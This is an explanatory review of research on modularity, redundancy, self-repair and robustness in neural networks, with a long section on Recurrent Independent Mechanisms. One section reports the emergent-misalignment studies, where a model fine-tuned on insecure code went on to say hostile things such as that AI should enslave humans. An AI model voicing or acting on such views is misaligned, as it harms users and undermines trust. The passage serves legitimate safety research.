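Retraining a downstream component can fix problems caused by a change upstream, but not always. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a *self-defeating improvement* as one that makes a model better at its own task but makes a second model that uses its output worse, even after the second model is retrained. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A second model that identifies breeds from those representations then has less information to use, and retraining it cannot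 recover what the first model discarded.

In another example from Wu and colleagues, the first model places data points on a plane and the second separates two classes with a straight line. The improved first model puts the points closer to their true positions, but a straight line can no longer separate the classes. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

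Completely insulating the second component would not work, because it needs information from the first. A red-ball component that ignored the blue ball would miss every collision between them. Conventional software handles this dependence with a specification, which lets a module's internals change as long as its outputs keep their agreed meaning. Wu and colleagues argue that trained models rarely behave like such modules because nobody has specified exactly what they do.

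### Backup parts

Engineers often get robustness in a different way, by giving several parts the same job. If three components each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If a task needs four such jobs to all come out right, it succeeds 66% of the time with one component per job and 89% with three.

Redundancy competes with the idea of one component per mechanism. Two copies of a component are about as far from independent as possible in Schölkopf and colleagues' sense, because a compressed description of both is hardly longer than a description of one. Copies also use up capacity, since twelve components can do twelve jobs without backup or four jobs with three components each. And they make the network harder to study, because a researcher who ablates one of three copies may see no effect and conclude that the component does nothing.

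Voting components can be insulated from each other, but a standby component that starts working only when the main one fails can't be insulated from it. Because the standby has to respond to the main component's removal, it fails the removal test. Trained networks sometimes compensate for an ablation in a similar way, so a low score on that test may be a sign of robustness.

Backup parts must not share errors. Suppose three voters answer ten questions, and each gets two wrong, with no question missed by more than one voter. The majority is right on all ten. If we replace the first voter with a better one that misses only one question, but the second voter also misses that question, the majority gets it wrong. Sculley and colleagues warn that improving one model can make a group of models that vote or average their outputs less accurate in this way.

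Copies also do little against the kind of shift that independent components are meant to handle. If the three voting copies have all learned how an ordinary ball rolls, all three will be wrong about a sticky one. Copies protect mainly against faults and noise that affect each copy separately, while insulation limits how far damage from any cause can spread.

A network can have both. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2023) showed this in simulated evolution. The networks consisted of a few nodes that were each on or off, and about 1% of the nodes flipped at random at every step. The simulation kept the networks that most reliably computed AND, which is "on" only if both inputs are on. In most of the 150 populations, the networks evolved to represent the two answers with patterns that differed in nearly every node. If one node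 flipped, the pattern was still much closer to the one for the right answer than to the one for the wrong answer, and the network restored it. The median error rate was almost ten times lower than the rate of random flips.

When the networks had to compute two unrelated ANDs, they split into two separate modules, and errors in one could never reach the other. Without noise, they showed no obvious structure. When two ANDs shared one input, the network again formed two modules, each with its own backup nodes, and kept a connection for the shared input. But when one AND fed into the next, so that only three combinations of answers were possible, the network stored the whole result in a single pattern across all its nodes. So, at least in very small networks, modules can be both internally redundant and separate from each other, but this depends on the task.

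### Containment and cheaper repair

One guarantee of perfect insulation is containment. If a shift affects one of four components and the other three are insulated under input change, the errors of those three stay the same, and any increase in error comes from the affected component. This limits the loss when the score is a sum over the components, but not when the answer needs all of them.

Experiments in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) show containment under favourable conditions. Networks of separate experts lost less accuracy than dense networks when the researchers added noise to the inputs. But the data had a perfectly modular structure, and the researchers sent each input to the correct expert, so the networks did not have to learn how to divide the inputs among the experts.

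The other guarantee is easier repair, which requires insulation under learning. In the network with four separate blocks, an engineer can retrain the 10,000 weights in the sticky ball's block without changing the other 30,000. The engineer needs new data only for the sticky ball, because this retraining cannot affect the other three forecasts. In a monolithic network, the same repair could alter all 160,000 weights, so the training data would also have to include ordinary balls to keep their forecasts from getting worse.

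To repair a system with little effort, we also need to know which component to repair. This is easy to tell when each component makes a forecast that we can compare with its own ball, but much harder when many components contribute to one answer. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes an image-captioning system in which the components' errors were so interwoven that nobody could work out how much each had contributed to a bad caption.

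## How far a change to one part spreads in trained networks

Most trained networks have no built-in modules, so testing whether their parts are insulated from each other requires first finding out which weights do which job. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with *weight masks*. A mask has a zero or a one for each weight, and multiplying the weights by it switches off those matched with a zero. The researchers trained a network, froze its weights and then trained a mask on one sub-task. This training rewarded correct answers and penalised each weight kept, so the remaining weights were roughly the ones the sub-task needed.

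In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, depending on an extra input, and to keep only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, so the network could have used mostly the same weights for both. The masks for the two operations overlapped near the inputs and outputs but less in the layers between, so ordinary training had partly separated the operations. With the addition mask applied, a simple layered network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. In the same test, a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

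In a second experiment, the network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, each with its own inputs and outputs. The network could have used the same weights to add both pairs. The table shows the layered network's accuracy; a random guess is right 1% of the time.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
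| All except those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |

The network had learned addition twice, in two nearly separate places, so removing one copy had little effect on the other. The two tasks were identical, so this separation came from their separate inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks rarely reuse weights because the same weights would have to both carry numbers to a shared adder and transform them. A network that forecasts the motion of four balls might likewise learn the law of rolling four times, each time from a single ball.

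They found the same lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. They trained a network on all the commands, then trained a mask on a set where "jump" appeared only by itself. The mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move, and the masked network did badly on longer commands containing "jump". So the network had used extra weights for particular combinations, even though the same rules covered all of them.

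### Splitting a finished network into parts

A masked network can keep its overall accuracy and still behave differently on difficult inputs. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, therefore set a stricter test for networks that sort inputs into classes. They make one copy of the network per class, mask out half of each copy's units, and let the copy with the highest score decide the class. The split passes if it meets three conditions:

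- The copies together disagree with the original on at most 10% of the inputs it was least sure about, which are the least certain fifth.
- No two copies overlap by more than 50%, where overlap is the number of units in both copies divided by the number in at least one.
- Each copy drops at least 30% of the units.

A small language model called BERT passed when sorting texts into the 14 classes of the DBPedia data set. The copies disagreed with it on 5% of the uncertain inputs, and the largest overlap was 36%. The same model failed on news articles in four classes, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers also failed because their copies disagreed with the originals too often. The paper's abstract describes language models as largely separable and vision models as often not, but the claim about language models rests on one success in two tasks.

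The pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Two randomly chosen halves of a network share, on average, a quarter of all units and together cover three quarters, an overlap of 33%. The most similar pair of DBPedia copies overlapped only slightly more, at 36%, and each shared more than half of its units with the other. Disabling one copy's units in the original network would therefore probably harm other classes too. Lee and colleagues did not test this, because each of their components is a separate copy.

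Their experiments show why a test needs a limit on overlap. A standard method for removing unneeded weights reached 1% disagreement on DBPedia, but its sub-networks overlapped by 99%, so it had found nearly the same one 14 times.

### Encouraging separation with a sparsity penalty

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tried to make networks easier to split by changing the training. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units. It took in two numbers, *a* and *b*, as seven binary digits each and learned five rules at once: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). During training they added a penalty on the absolute value of each weight. Unlike ordinary weight decay, which pushes less as a weight shrinks, this penalty pushes small weights as hard as large ones, so it can drive unneeded weights to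 zero.

To find which weights mattered for each of the five rules, researchers set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each rule's output changed. They then scored how specialised the important weights were, from 0 if each affected all five rules equally to 1 if each affected only one.

In the deepest hidden layer, the typical score rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer stayed mostly shared, so a fault there could still reach every rule. A penalty on squared weights produced much less specialisation in the deeper layers, which is consistent with Qian and colleagues' result on weight decay.

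The researchers next kept only the most important weights for one rule, at most a quarter of each layer, and set the others to zero. The network still did well on that rule and worse on the others. They also computed *a*(*a* + *b*) without retraining anything, by feeding the output of the addition weights into the multiplication weights. With strong penalties, this worked about as well as the full network did on the same rule. These accuracies count individual binary digits, so guessing gets about half of them right. The researchers had to make the connection by hand, so the result does not contradict Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks seldom reuse their parts by themselves.

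In Shi and colleagues' networks, the rules affected each other during training, even with a strong sparsity penalty. They trained new networks with the error on one rule counted five times, which should have made little difference to the other four if the rules had developed independently. Emphasising *ab* raised the average accuracy on all five rules. Emphasising *a*² raised accuracy on *a*² but lowered the average on the others, and emphasising addition lowered accuracy on addition as well as on the other rules. They did not run the direct test of insulation under learning, which would be to retrain one rule's weights and check the other rules.

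They also compared one shared network with five separate ones. By a rough estimate, training the shared network and finding its parts took about a fifth as much computation, but it got only 76% of the binary digits right, compared with 87% for the separate networks.

### Self-repair in language models

Most language models are *transformers*. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to give every possible next token a score, called a *logit*. *Attention layers*, each made up of several *heads*, bring in information from earlier tokens. *MLP layers* process each token's information separately.

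Because the components' outputs are added together, researchers can calculate how much an attention head contributes directly to the correct token's score. If a head contributes 0.5 and no other component changes its output, ablating the head lowers the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3, an effect called *self-repair*.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how later layers respond to a change in one layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player plays, and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. When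 the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two reactions restored about 70% of the lost score.

Most other attention layers hardly changed in response. This model was trained without *dropout*, a method that randomly disables units during training, so the earlier hypothesis that models learn to self-repair because of dropout can't explain the result here.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after they removed a head that had been supporting it.

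They identified two causes, neither of which requires a backup part. First, the model divides the running total by its overall size before computing the scores. Removing a head tends to shrink the total, so the division makes everything that remains count for more. In a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. Second, some neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

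### Backups or counterweights?

The best-known candidates for real backup parts are in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help it choose "Mary". With no heads removed, "Mary" scores 2.57 higher than "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

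Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact network. To find backups, they ablate each candidate twice, once with the three main heads present and once without them, and look for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect when the main heads are absent. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. But it only works if researchers already know which heads are the main ones.

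Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components are not dormant at all. They studied four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of the signal in these neurons. They wrote the strength as λ, with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a value halfway between "true" and "false", and −1 for the signal from the opposite statement. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

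*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ

Here *own* is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If γ is negative, Ahmad and colleagues call the component a *counterweight*. For example, if *own* is 3 and γ is −3, the component contributes 0 when the signal is normal, 1.5 when the signal is at half strength, and 3 when the signal is gone. A dormant backup would contribute nothing until most of the signal had gone, but someone who tested only with the signal normal and with it gone would mistake the counterweight for one.

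Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted their contributions at strengths in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The components were selected for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for others. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the "Mary and John" task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

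This explanation also fits Gong and colleagues' results, because a counterweight can have almost no effect in the intact network and a large one after an ablation. It also means that these components are not insulated from the neurons they respond to, even in normal use. A counterweight gives some protection against a faulty signal because it cancels part of any change in that signal, but it cancels the same part of a correct signal. As McGrath and colleagues point out, nobody ablates a layer in ordinary use, so recovery from ablation is only indirect evidence that a model will cope with a distribution shift.

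### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If a model's abilities were insulated from each other during learning, fine-tuning it to write a certain kind of code would not change its answers to other questions.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more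 than the code itself.

This clearly shows that changing one behaviour can change another, but it is weaker evidence about components, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout a network. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) came closer to changing a single part by producing the same effect with only a *rank-1 adapter*, which adds the product of a column and a row of numbers to one table of weights. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, that means training 10,000 numbers while the 25 million original weights stay fixed. Even such a small, local change could affect the model's behaviour on many subjects.

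The lack of insulation between parts can also make a network easier to repair. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour. Perfect insulation would have confined the harm to one subject, but it would also have prevented a repair in one subject from fixing any others.

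### Training networks to come apart

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name for putting chosen knowledge in chosen weights during training. Before training, a developer labels some examples, such as all texts about viruses, and reserves some weights for them. When the network trains on a labelled example, a mask blocks updates to all other weights. After training, the developer can delete the reserved weights and with them much of the knowledge.

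Not every virus text needs a label. Once the reserved weights predict virus texts well, an unlabelled one produces only a small error, so the other weights learn little of the same material from it. Filtering the training data lacks this advantage, because the network learns from every virus text the filter misses.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used a later version of the method to remove biology from a small language model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, the method balanced removing biology against keeping other knowledge better than data filtering did. Restoring the biology by fine-tuning took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a trained model. These experiments measure how well the rest of the model is insulated when one part is removed. The main practical drawback is that developers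 must decide what they may want to remove, and label it, before training.

*FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and its collaborators, describes a mixture of experts whose parts train separately. Each data owner starts with the same public model and trains a new expert on private data, while the public model's weights stay frozen. Training alongside the same frozen model helps the experts work together later. The owners share their experts without sharing their data, and a user can include or leave out any expert without retraining.

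In this design, training one expert can't change the weights of another, so the experts are completely insulated from each other during learning. Across 31 tasks, adding the separately trained experts improved on the public model by an average of 41%. The combined model also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data, using the same amount of computation.

This design makes the model larger and increases the compute needed to run it. The largest version had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion of them for each token, or 54%, compared with about 3% in DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The experts still depend on the frozen layers they share, so an input that those layers handle badly can affect all the experts at once.

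## Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, a network built from separate modules

The experts in FlexOlmo stay separate because different owners train them. With *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, or RIMs, released in 2019 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2021, Goyal and colleagues tried to get separate modules from a single training run. Their work is the fullest early test of the five-step argument, because they built the network around the idea that mechanisms in the world change separately, then tested it on data that differed from its training data.

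### One time step

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of its input, called its *state*. In 2019 the usual recurrent network was an *LSTM*, which has trained gates that control what enters and leaves the state. RIMs replaces one large LSTM with several small ones. A typical version has six modules, each with its own weights and a state of 100 numbers, instead of a single state of 600. Like the four blocks for four balls, this design leaves out most of the possible connections between states, here five sixths.

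At each step, the modules compete to read the input. The competition uses *attention*, which looks things up by similarity. The network turns each module's state into a list of numbers called a *query* and turns the input into another list called a *key*. The better the two match, the higher the module's score. There is also a null input, which consists of zeros and therefore always scores 0. If module *k* has score *s*ₖ, softmax gives the real input a share of

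*a*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / (exp(*s*ₖ) + exp(0))

and the null input gets the rest, 1 − *a*ₖ. The modules with the smallest null shares win, and the designer decides in advance how many winners there are. Suppose four modules have scores of 2, −1, 0.4 and −0.2. Their null shares are 0.12, 0.73, 0.40 and 0.55, so if there are two winners, they are the first and the third.

Each winner updates its state with its own weights:

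*h*′ₖ = LSTMₖ(*h*ₖ, *a*ₖ*v*)

where *h*ₖ is the old state and *v* is a processed version of the input. The losers' states stay exactly as they were. The winners then read from all the modules, including the losers, which may hold useful information from earlier steps:

new *h*ₖ = *h*′ₖ + Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is the information that module *j* makes available, and *w*ₖⱼ is a softmax weight that depends on how well a second query from module *k* matches a key from module *j*.

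A video input has many positions, and different modules can attend to different ones. But if the input is a single list of numbers, every module receives the same *v*, multiplied by a different *a*ₖ. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *RigLSTM*, criticise this because it makes it harder for the modules to take on different jobs.

RIMs has two of the three kinds of sparsity, since it has no direct weights between the modules' states and activates only some modules at each step. The modules interact infrequently and through a narrow channel, but their interactions are not strictly sparse. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every active module reads at least a little from every other module. Goyal and colleagues mention that a designer could restrict each active module to a few partners.

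The design also does not guarantee that training changes only the winning modules' weights. A losing module keeps its state for that step, but its weights can still change if a winning module read from it and then contributed to an error.

### Longer gaps

In the copying task, a network reads ten digits followed by a long run of blanks, and then has to reproduce the digits. Goyal and colleagues trained networks with 50 blanks and tested them with 200. All of the networks had a loss of 0.00 with 50 blanks.

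| Network | Loss with 200 blanks |
|---|---|
| RIMs, two to four of six modules active | 0.00 |
| Relational memory network | 0.13 |
| Transformer | 0.54 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 2.54 |
| LSTM, 600 units | 3.56 |
| LSTM, 300 units | 4.32 |

The relational memory network and the Neural Turing Machine are earlier designs whose memory is divided into several parts. If these losses are averages per digit, guessing equally among the nine possible digits would give a loss of about 2.2, so the LSTMs lost track of the digits and also assigned high probability to wrong ones.

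In the ablations in the paper's appendix, a version with just one module, and so no competition, had a loss of 0.2. It differs from an LSTM mainly in that it can also read its own state through attention. Most of the improvement from 3.56 to 0.00 therefore does not require dividing the network into modules. Competition seems to account for much of the rest. With nine modules, the loss was 0.24 when all nine were active and at most 0.01 when three to six were.

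Without communication between modules, the networks' losses with 200 blanks ranged from 0.56 to 5.0. But most of these networks had not learned the task properly even with 50 blanks, where their losses ranged from 0.2 to 3.3, so this ablation is poor evidence about longer gaps in particular. It does show that the modules needed to communicate, even though the researchers describe the task as two independent patterns, one with digits arriving and one with blanks.

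Wang and colleagues, who were not involved in the original work, ran a similar test. With 200 blanks, RIMs got 95% of the digits right and an LSTM got 25%. With 400 blanks, the figures were 85% and 16%. When each step contained eight digits instead of one, RIMs fell to 52% with 200 blanks, against 12% for the LSTM. Wang and colleagues therefore reproduced the large advantage of RIMs over the LSTM, but not the original perfect score.

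### Larger images

Goyal and colleagues also had networks identify handwritten digits by reading an image one pixel at a time. They trained the networks on images of 14 × 14 pixels, or 196 steps, and tested them on larger versions of up to 576 steps.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
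| RIMs, all 6 active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM, 600 units | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Relational memory network | 89.6% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

The researchers expected some modules to process the digit's pixels and others to stay inactive over the empty background, which would protect what they had stored. The results with four active modules fit that explanation, but the results with five do not. If sparse activation made the network robust, five active modules should have done better than six, but they did clearly worse on both of the larger sizes, and worse than the LSTM at 19 × 19. The figures are averages over three runs with no indication of how much the runs varied, so the differences may partly be due to chance. Even the best version misread 62% of the largest images.

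Later designs improved on these results. In *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) stacked several layers of modules and let higher layers send information to lower ones. Their network reached 51.4% at 24 × 24. The design by Wang and colleagues, in which each module selects among several processed versions of the input, reached 59.6%.

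Wang and colleagues' ablations help to explain the improvement. At 24 × 24, activating all the modules lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 54.0%, choosing the active modules at random lowered it to 50.4%, and giving every module the same unprocessed input lowered it to 35.8%. So in this design, how the modules read the input affected accuracy much more than which modules were active.

### Balls that appear and disappear

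The bouncing-ball videos test the original argument more directly. Goyal and colleagues gave each network 15 frames and had it predict the next 35. RIMs predicted better than an LSTM when the number of balls changed and when a "curtain" hid part of the scene. Doubling the size of the LSTM hardly changed the gap.

They published these results mainly as graphs. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of RIMs because the original code for this task was not available. They reported the errors below, each the best of five runs.

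| Trained on | Tested on | RIMs | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 balls | 4 balls | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| 4 balls | 6–8 balls | 57.1 | 72.8 |
| 6–8 balls | 6–8 balls | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| 6–8 balls | 4 balls | 44.3 | 54.5 |

After training on four balls, RIMs had a lower error than the LSTM on four balls. Adding balls raised RIMs' error by 76% and the LSTM's by 85%, which is not a large difference in robustness. The evidence that RIMs is more robust is more convincing when balls are removed. After training on six to eight balls, the LSTM had the lower error on that number, but removing some raised its error by 89%, compared with 36% for RIMs.

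This does not mean that each ball had its own module. In Wang and colleagues' version of RIMs, only two of the five modules were active at each frame, and an inactive module's state does not change. Since all four balls move in every frame, one module per ball would leave at least two of the stored positions out of date.

Goyal and colleagues looked for a division of labour more directly. They gave each of six modules its own horizontal strip of the picture and recorded which modules were active. Early in training, the active modules tended to be the ones whose strips contained balls, but this pattern weakened as the predictions improved. They suggest that the network needed input about the balls less often once it could predict their motion. This explanation is plausible, but it does not establish what each module was doing. Other researchers later built a benchmark to study that question.

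Using one module per ball may also be a poor solution. Each module in RIMs has its own update rule, so four identical balls would require learning the same law of motion four times. *Reusable Slotwise Mechanisms* (2023) describes a design that avoids this by storing each object's state in a separate *slot* and choosing each slot's update rule from a shared set, so that one rule can apply to any number of balls.

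### Robots, translation and games

One of the clearest results for sparse activation comes from a simulated running robot. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to control the robot by imitating an expert, using only images, and then disturbed its joints in ways that had not occurred in training. The LSTM's reward fell by 54%, from 5,400 to 2,500. The reward for RIMs fell by 28%, from 5,300 to 3,800, with three of six modules active, and by 51% with all six active. The modules alone therefore gave very little protection, and limiting how many were active gave much more. The reason is less clear, because a disturbance to the joints affects the whole body, so the result can't be explained simply by damage staying inside one module.

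In another task, an agent in a grid of squares had to fetch a particular object from among distractors. An agent using RIMs succeeded every time when the distractors were familiar. It sometimes failed with new kinds of distractors, but still did much better than one using an LSTM.

The researchers also trained networks to translate English into German, using parliamentary debates and news, and tested them on transcribed talks. Adding French to the training lowered the LSTM's score on German from 21.3 to 20.4 and raised the RIMs score from 23.7 to 24.2. The score of a Transformer stayed at 22.9. We would expect this if learning one language interfered less with the other in a network of separate modules, but the differences are small.

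The largest set of experiments used Atari video games. With five of six modules active, RIMs had a higher average score than an LSTM in 35 of the 41 games listed, the same score in one and a lower score in five. The score rose from about 26,000 to 230,000 in *Demon Attack* but fell from 13,000 to 1,800 in *Kangaroo*. A version in which the modules did not compete for the input did worse than the full design but still beat the LSTM. These results suggest that RIMs were a good general-purpose replacement for an LSTM in 2019, but they are weak evidence about robustness because the agents played the same games in training and testing. Goyal and colleagues do point out that the data an agent sees changes as the agent improves.

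### Does one module survive changes to another?

Goyal and colleagues write that a module should "maintain its own independent functionality even as other RIMs are changed". This claim is the insulation step of the argument, and good scores on new data do not establish it. They tested it directly only by ablating single modules on videos of drifting digits and judging the results by eye. After similar ablations, LSTMs, Transformers and other networks produced nothing meaningful. But an LSTM has no obvious part that corresponds to one module, so a fair comparison is hard to make.

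The paper does not report testing whether the modules stay insulated from each other during learning or when the input changes, though both tests would have been fairly easy in a network with clearly marked modules.

*Modular Neural Networks for Video Prediction* (Lin, 2022), an independent master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, found that RIMs predicted videos at least as well as related networks. But allowing only some modules to be active made the predictions much worse, which contradicts the original paper. Communication between modules also made them so dependent on each other that none could make a reasonable prediction alone.

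Both studies found that the modules in RIMs can become dependent on each other. Goyal and colleagues could prevent this by keeping few modules active, but Lin found that leaving modules inactive reduced accuracy. If both are right, a designer may have to choose between accurate predictions and modules that work separately. The evidence for this is thin, since Goyal and colleagues relied on looking at pictures and Lin's finding comes from a single thesis.

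Lin then extended the separation to the rest of the network. The new version divided each picture into objects before the modules read it, and decoded each module's output separately instead of using one shared decoder. Each module then attended to one object at a time, and predictions improved considerably on both data sets. Separate modules in the middle of a network may therefore help little if everything before and after them is shared.

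### Fast modules and slow attention

Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, a follow-up by a group that included three of the original researchers, changed how RIMs learns. Their idea was that when a task changes, the contents of a few modules should adapt quickly, while the rules for choosing and connecting modules should stay fairly stable. They alternated between two kinds of update:

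- **Fast:** change the weights of the active modules after short stretches of experience, with the attention weights fixed.
- **Slow:** change the attention weights after stretches four times as long, with the modules fixed.

This method's fast updates don't change inactive modules, which gives them some protection during learning that they lack in the original. Updating only the active modules also worked much better than updating all of them.

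In the main test of transfer, an agent learned to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small space, then had to do the same in larger ones without further training. In the hardest version, the new method succeeded 47% of the time, an LSTM 19% and ordinary RIMs 2%. In an easier version, ordinary RIMs succeeded 89% of the time and the other two 100%. So the original design did not reliably transfer better than a monolithic network, even in work by some of its inventors.

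Control experiments support training the attention weights slowly and the modules quickly, in two separate loops. Learning was worse when the speeds were swapped, and simply giving attention a lower learning rate, without the separate loops, slowed learning. But an LSTM also improved when the researchers trained its parts at two speeds. They did not include that LSTM in the transfer test, so we can't tell how much of the modular network's lead in that test came from the modules and how much from the training schedule.

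Madan and colleagues also switched off active modules at random. With three active modules, the agent needed 192 frames to complete 20 episodes. With two it needed 243, and with one it needed 2,179. They interpret this as evidence that the modules have specific roles. It could also mean that the task needs more computing capacity than one module has, in which case three interchangeable modules might show the same pattern. To distinguish these explanations, they would need to show that removing different modules harms different abilities.

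The pattern of module activity did show some signs of this. One module was always active when the agent was about to reach its goal, and another when it came to a fork in a corridor. But these observations come from 20 episodes, and three of the five modules are active at any moment, so a module that is nearly always active would also fit this description.

### Transformer versions and later descendants

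Transformers were already replacing recurrent networks when RIMs appeared, and some of the RIMs researchers soon adapted the idea to Transformers. *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms* (Lamb, He and colleagues, 2021) divides the information at each position among several modules with their own weights. The modules exchange information through a small attention layer. They also compete, but less strictly than in RIMs, because a softmax determines how much each module can update and none is completely inactive.

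The researchers first tested this on images with a handwritten digit on the left and an unrelated photograph on the right. Two modules divided each image almost exactly down the middle. Early in training they had divided it mostly into light and dark pixels, and the more useful division emerged gradually. This is good evidence that modules can match separate sources of data when there are two modules and two obvious sources.

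The benefits on ordinary language were small. In a version of BERT with 130 million parameters, the modules reduced the loss from 2.040 to 2.027. On five language tests, the version with competition scored within 0.3 points of an ordinary network of the same size. The researchers left the first two layers and the last one undivided, because a network with every layer divided did slightly worse than an ordinary one.

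Their experiment on removing noise from speech is more relevant to robustness, because it tested the networks both on familiar kinds of recordings and on a different data set. On a standard quality scale, the best scores were:

| Network | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 2.727 | 2.517 |
| Modules without competition | 2.754 | 2.503 |
| Modules with competition | 2.742 | 2.575 |

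Competition helped slightly in new conditions but not in familiar ones, as the argument for insulated modules predicts. But the differences are only a few hundredths of a point, and the paper does not report how much the scores varied between training runs.

The more recent *Slot State Space Models* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of separate states to state space models, a newer kind of recurrent network that handles long sequences efficiently. Each state, called a slot, updates independently, and attention passes information between slots. The paper reports substantial improvements over other sequence models in tasks with several objects and in understanding long videos.

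RIMs itself has had few independent tests, and few direct successors appeared in 2025 and 2026. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes an exploring agent that uses the layered version of RIMs by Mittal and colleagues. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) cites RIMs as a precedent for modules that revise their states using context and feedback.

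Thornton, Shey and Su (2026) used RIMs as a baseline for their own network, FRANK, in *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*. They trained each network to keep a running total of digits and report the total's last digit. The training sequences had 5 to 20 digits, and the longest test sequences had two million. FRANK stayed perfectly accurate in six of ten training runs. RIMs did so in none of its ten runs, and the other baselines also never did. Two of the three researchers work at a company named after FRANK, so an outside comparison would be useful.

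The task follows one simple rule throughout, so it does not test what happens when one of several mechanisms changes. RIMs succeeded with blanks four times as long as those in training, but this task suggests that their success does not extend to much longer sequences of other kinds.

FRANK is also modular, but all of its parts are active at every step. The parts differ in structure and include recurrent modules, a memory and a simple pathway that reacts only to the current input. When the researchers damaged one part at a time, the pattern of harm varied across four tasks, which they attribute to the parts' different structures. They acknowledge that they have not run the necessary control, a version of FRANK with identical parts. When they set a random 10% of all weights to zero, a monolithic recurrent network kept 99.6% accuracy, while FRANK, the next best, kept 65.6%.

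## Whether modules take on separate jobs during training

It was hard to tell whether the modules in RIMs had taken on separate jobs, because nobody has a list of the jobs involved in predicting a video. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) avoided this problem in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* by generating data from rules they chose.

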